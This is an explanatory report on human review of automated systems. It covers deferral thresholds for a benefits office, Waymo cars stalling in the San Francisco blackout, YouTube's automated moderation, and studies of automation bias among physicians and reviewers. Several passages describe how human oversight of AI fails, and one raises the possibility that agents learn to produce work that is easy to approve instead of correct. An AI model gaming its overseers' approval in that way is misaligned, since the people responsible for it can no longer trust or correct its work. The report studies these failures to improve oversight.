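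The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard for what an automated car does while it waits for help. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the car may keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, but that simply pausing in a live lane, which a human driver would not do, does not meet the standard. A car that does this arguably belongs at level 3 automation instead of level 4.

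Holding a claim is not a neutral choice for a benefits office, because the tenant goes without money. The office could keep paying last month's amount when an existing award comes up for renewal, and give new claimants an advance and correct it later.

A fallback state that is safe for one case may be unsafe when many cases enter it at once. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but Smith noticed in images from San Francisco that some stopped taxis were blocking others. A €300 advance is a small risk for the office, but advances on 6,000 waiting claims total €1.8 million. The office should decide in advance how long a claim can stay in its fallback state and how many claims can be in that state at once.

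### Why the queue outlasts the problem

In the visible failure, reviewers receive 4,500 deferred claims a day but can handle only 3,300, so the queue grows by 1,200 a day. After five days, 6,000 claims are waiting, which is nearly two days' work for the whole staff.

Clearing the queue takes much longer than two days because new claims keep arriving. If engineers repair the system after the fifth day and deferrals fall back to 3,000 a day, caseworkers have 300 reviews a day to spare and need 20 working days to clear the 6,000 claims. If they use those 300 reviews for the audit sample, the queue never shrinks. To clear it in ten days and keep auditing, the office would need to raise its capacity by 600 claims a day, or 18%.

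On ordinary days, 300 spare reviews are enough to absorb chance variation in deferrals. A shift is harder to absorb because many claims become doubtful for the same reason in the same week. The event that causes the shift can also reduce the number of reviewers. A flood, for example, may bring in hundreds of urgent housing claims and keep caseworkers at home.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

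The office could shorten the queue by lowering its threshold, but this is dangerous if the claims have changed. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out when a lower threshold makes sense. In their setting, an AI model answers questions one at a time and gives a confidence level for each answer. The system either releases the answer or queues the question for human experts. There is a penalty for each wrong answer, each review, and the time each question spends in the queue.

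The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the marginal cost of deferral. This is the price of the review plus whatever one more question in the queue will cost later. At any given moment, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below

τ(*b*) = 1 − *M*(*b*)/*C*

where *b* is the length of the queue, *M*(*b*) the marginal cost of deferral and *C* the cost of an error. This is the office's cost rule for perfect reviewers, with *M*(*b*) in place of the review cost. In the experiments, the threshold fell as the queue grew, so fewer questions went to the experts when they were busiest. When the queue was full, the system could not defer anything.

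At the benefits office, each extra claim sent for review makes the queue one claim longer until the queue clears 20 working days later. Even if a day's wait costs a claimant only €1.25, this adds €25 to the €10 cost of the review. With caseworkers who are right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.97 − 35/500 = 0.90. On ordinary claims, a threshold of 0.90 would reduce deferrals to 2,200 a day and clear the queue in about five and a half days, but the system would make 60 more errors a day. The best threshold is probably between 0.90 and 0.95, because each extra claim costs less when the queue clears sooner.

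This reasoning works only if the system is still right about 90% of the claims it scores 0.90. Saketos and colleagues assume that the mix of questions and the model's accuracy never change, so their rule suits a queue that has grown by chance or because staff are ill. If the queue has grown because the claims are different, the office doesn't know how accurate the system is just below the old threshold. The office should then keep the old threshold and rely on the fallback state until caseworkers have checked some of the claims just below it.

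In the study, the system learns whether an answer was right only after it defers the question and an expert deals with it. A long queue therefore delays the information needed to set the threshold. The researchers' method, KL-PBD, uses a lower confidence bound to estimate the accuracy of answers at each confidence level. A level with few checked answers gets a low estimate, so the system defers more of those questions and learns from them. A simpler version that used the average so far could overestimate accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop deferring, and never collect the evidence to correct the error.

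The simulations used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with confidence measured as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. The experts could handle about 35 of every 100 questions and never made mistakes. On the medical questions, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and a policy that treated agreement as a true probability had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, the same policy was competitive with KL-PBD.

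An office with a long queue should review the audit sample before the other waiting cases. Otherwise, when the manager most needs the results, they will arrive nearly two days late.

### Finding reviewers and briefing them

There are few ways to add staff quickly. If every caseworker added two hours to an eight-hour day, capacity would rise to 4,125 claims, still 375 short of the 4,500 deferred. People who already know the work, such as trainers, team leaders and former caseworkers in other departments, would have to decide the rest. They need system access and recent practice before an alarm goes off, because arranging either may take longer than the emergency. If the office instead asked its caseworkers to decide all 4,500 claims in normal hours, they would have 27% less time for each claim, and more of their decisions would probably be wrong.

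The order in which staff handle cases also matters. A tenant who faces eviction next week should come before one who is asking for a small increase. Smith suspects that many driverless car companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded, which could make delays escalate beyond what the shortage alone would cause. When cars block one another, staff may have to free a particular car first. Similarly, an office may need to settle one person's income before it can decide the claims of everyone else in the household.

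Returning reviewers need to know why the claims have come back to them. For the riders' claims, the office could give caseworkers the full original files, the six known errors and a note on what has changed. The office should hide the system's suggested answers, because it has reason to doubt them. Sometimes one decision can settle many claims. If the errors come from the way the system averages irregular earnings, a senior caseworker can write down the correct method once for the others to apply.

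Human help can be harmful when it is based on poor information. Senator Markey's office describes an investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether the assistant was working from an outdated view of the road.

### Decisions the system has already made

Sending new claims to caseworkers doesn't help riders the system has already refused. In the three days before the alarm, it decided 5,250 claims from riders and got about 680 wrong. Rechecking all 5,250 would take the entire staff more than a day and a half.

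The office should begin with the refusals. If they make up the same share of riders' decisions as in the earlier example, 300 in 7,000, there are 225, which is fewer than the number of extra reviews caseworkers can do on an ordinary day. Overpayments can wait, as long as nobody demands the money back in the meantime.

The fault may also be older than three days, because the alarm only counts errors over that period. Stored audit results can suggest roughly when it began. Caseworkers can then work back week by week, checking a sample of decisions about riders, until the error rate looks normal. To do this, the office must have kept each file as the system received it, along with the score, the threshold and the software version. The office should also write to the people affected, because some won't have known they had reason to appeal.

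### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping in traffic. At a hearing on 9 January, the company declined to tell regulators how many had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed some figures in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services.

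Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. The company designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. This is a form of deferral in which the car's fallback is to wait at the junction for an answer.

Waymo usually needs few human assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions that the cars send but don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

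The company's filing and the city's reply together give this timeline:

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
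| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

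Between noon and 11 PM, the company recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, and staff or others retrieved it after the rest.

Waymo warns against using this count to measure its effect on traffic. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, and the total may include cars held up by erratic drivers, congestion or an ordinary merge. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The company also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

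KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that figure counts stops. Only 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged about two stops each. The count also doesn't show how long stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum, so a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one.

A shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its post about the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Spread over eleven hours, that is about 11 a minute, so seventy assistants could confirm every crossing if each answer took less than six minutes. But the requests came in a concentrated spike, the assistants also served other cities, and Waymo gives no figure for the requests or for the staff on duty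 that evening. Cars waiting for answers probably also caused jams that led to more requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### What the city criticised

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also for the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six the agency had found on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

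Suspending a service may do little at first. Waymo had stopped taking passengers before reports peaked, but its cars were still on the streets. A service that stops in an emergency needs a way to deal with cases already in progress. For a taxi company, that means having somewhere to send the cars, and people to fetch the ones that can't move.

The city's strongest complaint was that it couldn't reach anyone at Waymo. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The blackout had raised emergency calls that day to about 40% above average.

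The city admits that its records can't separate the effects of the taxis from those of the blackout, and it believes that busy staff left many incidents unreported. Waymo knew of only two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city's records contain at least four. The car at the substation was already in the way hours before the requests surged, so answering requests faster might not have prevented that delay.

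The city asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that expand with fleet size, hold joint exercises with local agencies, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. It is more concerned about a larger fleet in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake, than about assigning blame for what happened in December.

### A remedy with fewer questions for people

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer questions. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power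 outage*).

Marking a region removes human review from individual crossings when road conditions are least normal. The benefits office would do something similar if it responded to a sudden rise in riders' claims by letting the system decide them all.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and its cars have since crossed thousands of junctions with dark traffic lights. Waiting in one is dangerous too. If assistants approved almost every request, the confirmations mainly caused delay.

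Nobody outside Waymo can tell how often an assistant stopped a car from making an unsafe crossing, because the company hasn't published that figure. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose even how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo also hasn't reported how many of the 7,000 crossings took place without a confirmation, so the total doesn't show how safely the cars cross alone.

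The surge alert, by contrast, restores some human oversight of the fleet. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and an earlier warning could have shortened that delay. Together, the two changes give people fewer decisions about single cars and a better chance to decide whether to keep the fleet running. One informed decision about a region may well be worth more than hundreds of hurried confirmations. But Waymo should have to show that unconfirmed crossings are safe, and it still needs enough staff to answer the questions that remain.

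At the March hearing, the company said it could add remote assistants as demand rose and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. KQED quotes city supervisor Myrna Melgar, who considered the company's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a newer law under which a driverless car that holds up emergency crews for over half an hour can lead to a fine of as much as $10,000. The same law also sets stricter requirements for operator support, starting in 2028.

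A remedy for blackouts also doesn't cover other changes in conditions. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. An alert that counts questions about traffic lights would not have detected flat batteries. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Fewer cars on the road means fewer can need help at once, whatever the cause.

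### YouTube without its moderators

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its moderators home because of COVID-19. Its software normally flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to people, who clear millions of them every quarter. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could limit removals to what the remaining moderators could handle, which would leave more harmful videos online, or it could let the software remove more videos without human review and accept more mistakes.

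YouTube chose to remove more content. For suspected violent extremism and content that might endanger children, it accepted particularly low accuracy, and removals in those categories more than tripled. Total removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube restored 161,000 videos. The share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%.

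The restored videos amount to 1.4% of removals, but the error rate is unknown because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and nobody checked a random sample of the rest. The doubled success rate of appeals suggests that removals had become less accurate, although the kind of people who appealed may also have changed.

YouTube limited the harm by making its automatic decisions less severe. When it removed a video without human review, it did not issue a strike (a penalty against the creator's channel) unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them in advance.

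When few people were available, YouTube's software acted without them, while Waymo's cars waited for them. The better default depends on how serious each mistake would be. YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video, but a car that wrongly enters a junction may injure someone.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing moderators back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, and that the company needed people for subtler judgments about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube sent the returning moderators to the areas where they would have the greatest impact, but it announced no plan to re-examine the more than 97% of removals that nobody had appealed.

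## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

YouTube brought its moderators back because it trusted them more than its software on subtle cases. Any plan to restore human review relies on a similar belief, and the methods for setting thresholds express it as a number for how reliable reviewers are. Muric and Minton used 100%, and *READY or Not* started from 90%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food benefit, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%. The benefits office's figure of 97% is also an assumption. Researchers have tested such assumptions by giving reviewers wrong answers from a machine and counting how many they reject.

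### Heart sounds and a failing machine

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medical staff notice when an AI system gets steadily worse. The 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the system every time.

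The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six, then five, and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The others answered on their own first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Their first answers show how well people did without the machine.

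With the machine's help, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have accepted 42% of them. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly between blocks, so harder recordings can't explain the drop. Afterwards, six people (12.5%) reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

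Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging such a result. A person and a machine together should beat the machine alone, and they should do no worse than the person would unaided. In the first block, participants scored 81% to the machine's 90% because they overruled some correct recommendations. In the other three blocks they beat the machine but did worse than people working without it.

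The choice of standard matters to the benefits office because, if it compared its caseworkers only with the system, it could count a drop in their accuracy as a success. On the 3,000 claims deferred each day, the system's suggestions are right about 80% of the time, and caseworkers are assumed to be right 97% of the time. If seeing the suggestions lowered the caseworkers' accuracy to 90%, they would still be more accurate than the system, but their errors would rise from 90 a day to 300.

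Participants seem to have lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in those unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the system fell significantly only by the last block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% gave the system too much authority.

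The experiment differed from real use in several ways. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the system only got worse, always in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and little other information. Almost half had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the outcome. The last block is the hardest to interpret because two things changed at once. Unaided accuracy didn't fall there either, so the mismatched images probably didn't make the sounds harder to judge, but they may have changed how people treated the recommendations.

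### Wrong advice and experienced readers

An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much steeper fall. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the 2023 study, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

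Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The estimate was misleading in about half the readings.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
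|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the advanced residents were almost unaffected by the AI's errors. There were only ten of them, and they read reports written by ChatGPT instead of looking at images, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. The mammogram figures may overstate the problem, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the test were wrong, far more than in systems hospitals use, and no patient depended on the readings. In a third test, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight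 MR angiography*, AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without them.

Experience may help less when the case itself is unfamiliar. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI system was wrong. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

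Although the physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and to 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the right answer was 50. Treating the first group more often may have misled them, because at those rates they would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second.

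In a second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians rated its effectiveness at about 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a label can be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease. Caseworkers know a lot about rent claims, but they might be in a similar position when a new kind of claim arrives.

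Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned significantly worse. The trial doesn't show how physicians without the course would have done.

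### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who show automation bias rarely accept a system's answers blindly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI system's answer to each one, with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times.

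The physicians kept their own answer over the system's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They were checking the system, but their check often failed when a wrong answer came with a convincing source. Some of the gap may exist because the best-supported wrong answers were also the most plausible. A caseworker could make the same mistake if the software quoted a real sentence from a tenancy agreement and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

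People can also rely on the absence of a warning. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a similar problem could arise in an office where software highlights suspicious lines in a file and staff stop reading the others.

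In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. An office that has one caseworker check another's decision should therefore also hide the first decision from the one checking it.

Fading vigilance is a separate problem, because it can affect reviewers who would reject a wrong answer if they looked more closely. A caseworker who checks 30 audited decisions a day, at an error rate of 1%, will encounter an error about once every three days. Staying alert should be easier on deferred claims, where one suggestion in five is wrong.

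Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then watched 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. This fits the Claude Code experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

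Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer a person sees. A study in Nature Medicine, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on diagnosing skin conditions with AI help. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

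Loss of skill takes longer to appear and affects people even when the machine is switched off. *Augmentation or erosion* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The patients or the season may explain part of the drop, and the doctors may have become used to prompts without losing any skill, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

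A reviewer can keep the skill and still lose track of what is happening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this a loss of "situation awareness". A caseworker who returns to riders' claims after a year may know every rule about irregular earnings but not know that the delivery company changed its payslips in March.

### Trying the remedies

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer may reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. The skin study supports the practice. In the heart-sound experiment, however, the group that answered first did no better overall, and in the last block it got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and those physicians still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the system was wrong.

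Hiding the suggestion altogether may work better than showing it after reviewers have given their own answer. Once the heart-sound system began to fail, people answered more accurately without its help than with it.

Warnings can help reviewers if they are about the specific case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

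The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked. The general accuracy figure seems less likely to have helped, since the heart-sound participants were also given one and it may have made them overconfident in the system. The light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it would stay green if they all shared the error, as they might after a change in the income limit.

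Showing the machine's uncertainty seems to make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI prediction for each. The results depended on what else they saw:

| Shown with the prediction | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
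|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanations by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing probabilities helped people reject more wrong predictions, but they also rejected more correct ones. The display would make review worse in the benefits office's silent failure, because the wrong decisions there have scores as high as 0.98.

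Explanations from a language model did best on this test, but other experiments had less favorable results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. In the skin study, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Explanations may have worked on LSAT questions because each question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a layperson looking at a rash has much less to check an explanation against.

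Better displays can also speed up review without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An office that measured only speed and staff satisfaction would have adopted the interface without noticing this.

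Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known mistakes, called seeded errors, to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Someone who misses several could take a break, change tasks or retrain. The paper doesn't test whether this keeps people alert. In the heart-sound experiment, half the recommendations were wrong and few participants noticed the decline, so seeing more errors may not be enough to keep reviewers alert. With seeded errors, however, a supervisor can tell reviewers what they missed.

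Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people regularly do the task without AI. The colonoscopy study is a reason to try this, though it measured a decline, not a recovery. At the benefits office, such practice would add almost no work, because caseworkers who decide the audit sample without seeing the system's answers are already practising on ordinary claims, up to 300 times a day.

### Where people corrected the machine

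People do catch many errors. Even in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. In the benefits office's silent failure, the system makes about 228 errors a day on the riders' claims it decides alone. If caseworkers saw its suggestions and caught 58% of these errors, about 96 would remain, plus any they introduced by changing correct suggestions. This is far better than no review. But if caseworkers are right 97% of the time without the suggestions, hiding the suggestions would leave only about 53 errors.

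In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented facts, in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, for example an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% figure excludes any hallucinations they failed to recognise.

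The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also did better with the system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with it, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. They easily met the standard of doing no worse than an unaided person. They probably didn't beat the system alone, which was right on about 88% of the questions for which three physicians had rated the sources.

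*Augmentation or erosion* reports a wider gap in a trial of GPT-4, an older model. Physicians with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People may therefore lose accuracy either by overruling an accurate system or by following an inaccurate one. An office needs to measure its own staff on its own cases to know which risk is greater. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so their percentages may not hold in real work.

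### Reviewers whose accuracy changes during the day

The cost rule for thresholds includes the reviewer's accuracy, so in principle the threshold should change when that accuracy does. If the benefits office's caseworkers were right 97% of the time in the morning and 92% in the late afternoon, the best threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 during the day.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a system that makes this kind of adjustment. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Ordinary learning to defer treats the expert's chance of being right on a given case as fixed. Mou and colleagues let it depend on the time *t*, so the ideal system defers case *x* when

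*P*ₜ(expert is right | *x*) ≥ max *P*(*y* | *x*)

where the right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest answer *y*.

One version of the method learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a working session, such as the 30th image. Another uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier cases and takes as input whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right. The system gets feedback on the expert only from cases it deferred, because it has no record of how the expert would have decided the others.

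The researchers tested both versions on sequences of 50 everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. Both versions raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, the average AUROC of the machine and a simulated radiologist together rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. The simulated radiologist tired over the week, and the researchers exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare.

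Most of the benefit on the photographs came from knowing the expert's usual pattern over the day. The recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback about the expert. An office might therefore get much of the gain from a simple timetable that puts the most difficult claims first thing in the morning. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

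The method is risky after a distribution shift, because it assumes that the relationship between cases and right answers stays the same. If the income limit changed, the system would overestimate its accuracy and might take claims away from tired caseworkers when it was least able to decide them correctly. It could also fail to detect that a reviewer had recovered, since it gets no feedback while it isn't deferring cases to them. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and that experts should remain able to overrule the system.

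### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that AI agents, as companies now build them, erode the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent that carries out many steps produces more plans, actions and text than its user can follow, and it keeps asking for approval, so the user starts to approve without looking closely. Since the user no longer does the work, they lose track of it and eventually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then count approvals as success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

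The step about approval has the best support, because the Claude Code experiment and the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues both found people approving or accepting work they should have rejected. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner, and the colonoscopy study concerns doctors with a detection tool, not people supervising agents. The heart-sound experiment suggests another explanation. Participants' unaided accuracy never fell, so they still had the skill but deferred to the machine's answer. However, the experiment lasted a single session, which is too short to test whether skill fades over months. Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop from how developers use feedback, and they present it only as a possibility.

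They also reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. They don't expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, because tools can't cure fatigue or replace missing expertise. The experiments on displays mostly support their view, since several displays changed speed, confidence or trust without improving accuracy.

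Their answer to a third objection, that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary, is less complete. They argue that the objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. But a reviewer can make results worse long before a machine is perfect, as participants did in the first heart-sound block. Preserving people's attention and skill doesn't determine which cases they should review.

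Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, including breaks, rotation between tasks, and rewards for careful review instead of output. These seem sensible, but they leave less time for reviewing. With a five-minute break every hour, the benefits office would complete about 275 fewer reviews a day. With 3,000 deferred claims to decide, caseworkers would have time to audit only 25 automatic decisions a day instead of 300.

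## Testing the arrangement before and during use

A threshold, an alarm and a team of caseworkers can fail in combination even if each works well alone. For example, the benefits office's alarm might go off on time, but the manager might then find that half the extra reviewers have no logins. The office can look for such problems in advance by replaying a past shift, feeding the system artificially changed claims, planting errors in the review queue, and rehearsing a surge with its staff.

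### Replaying a past shift

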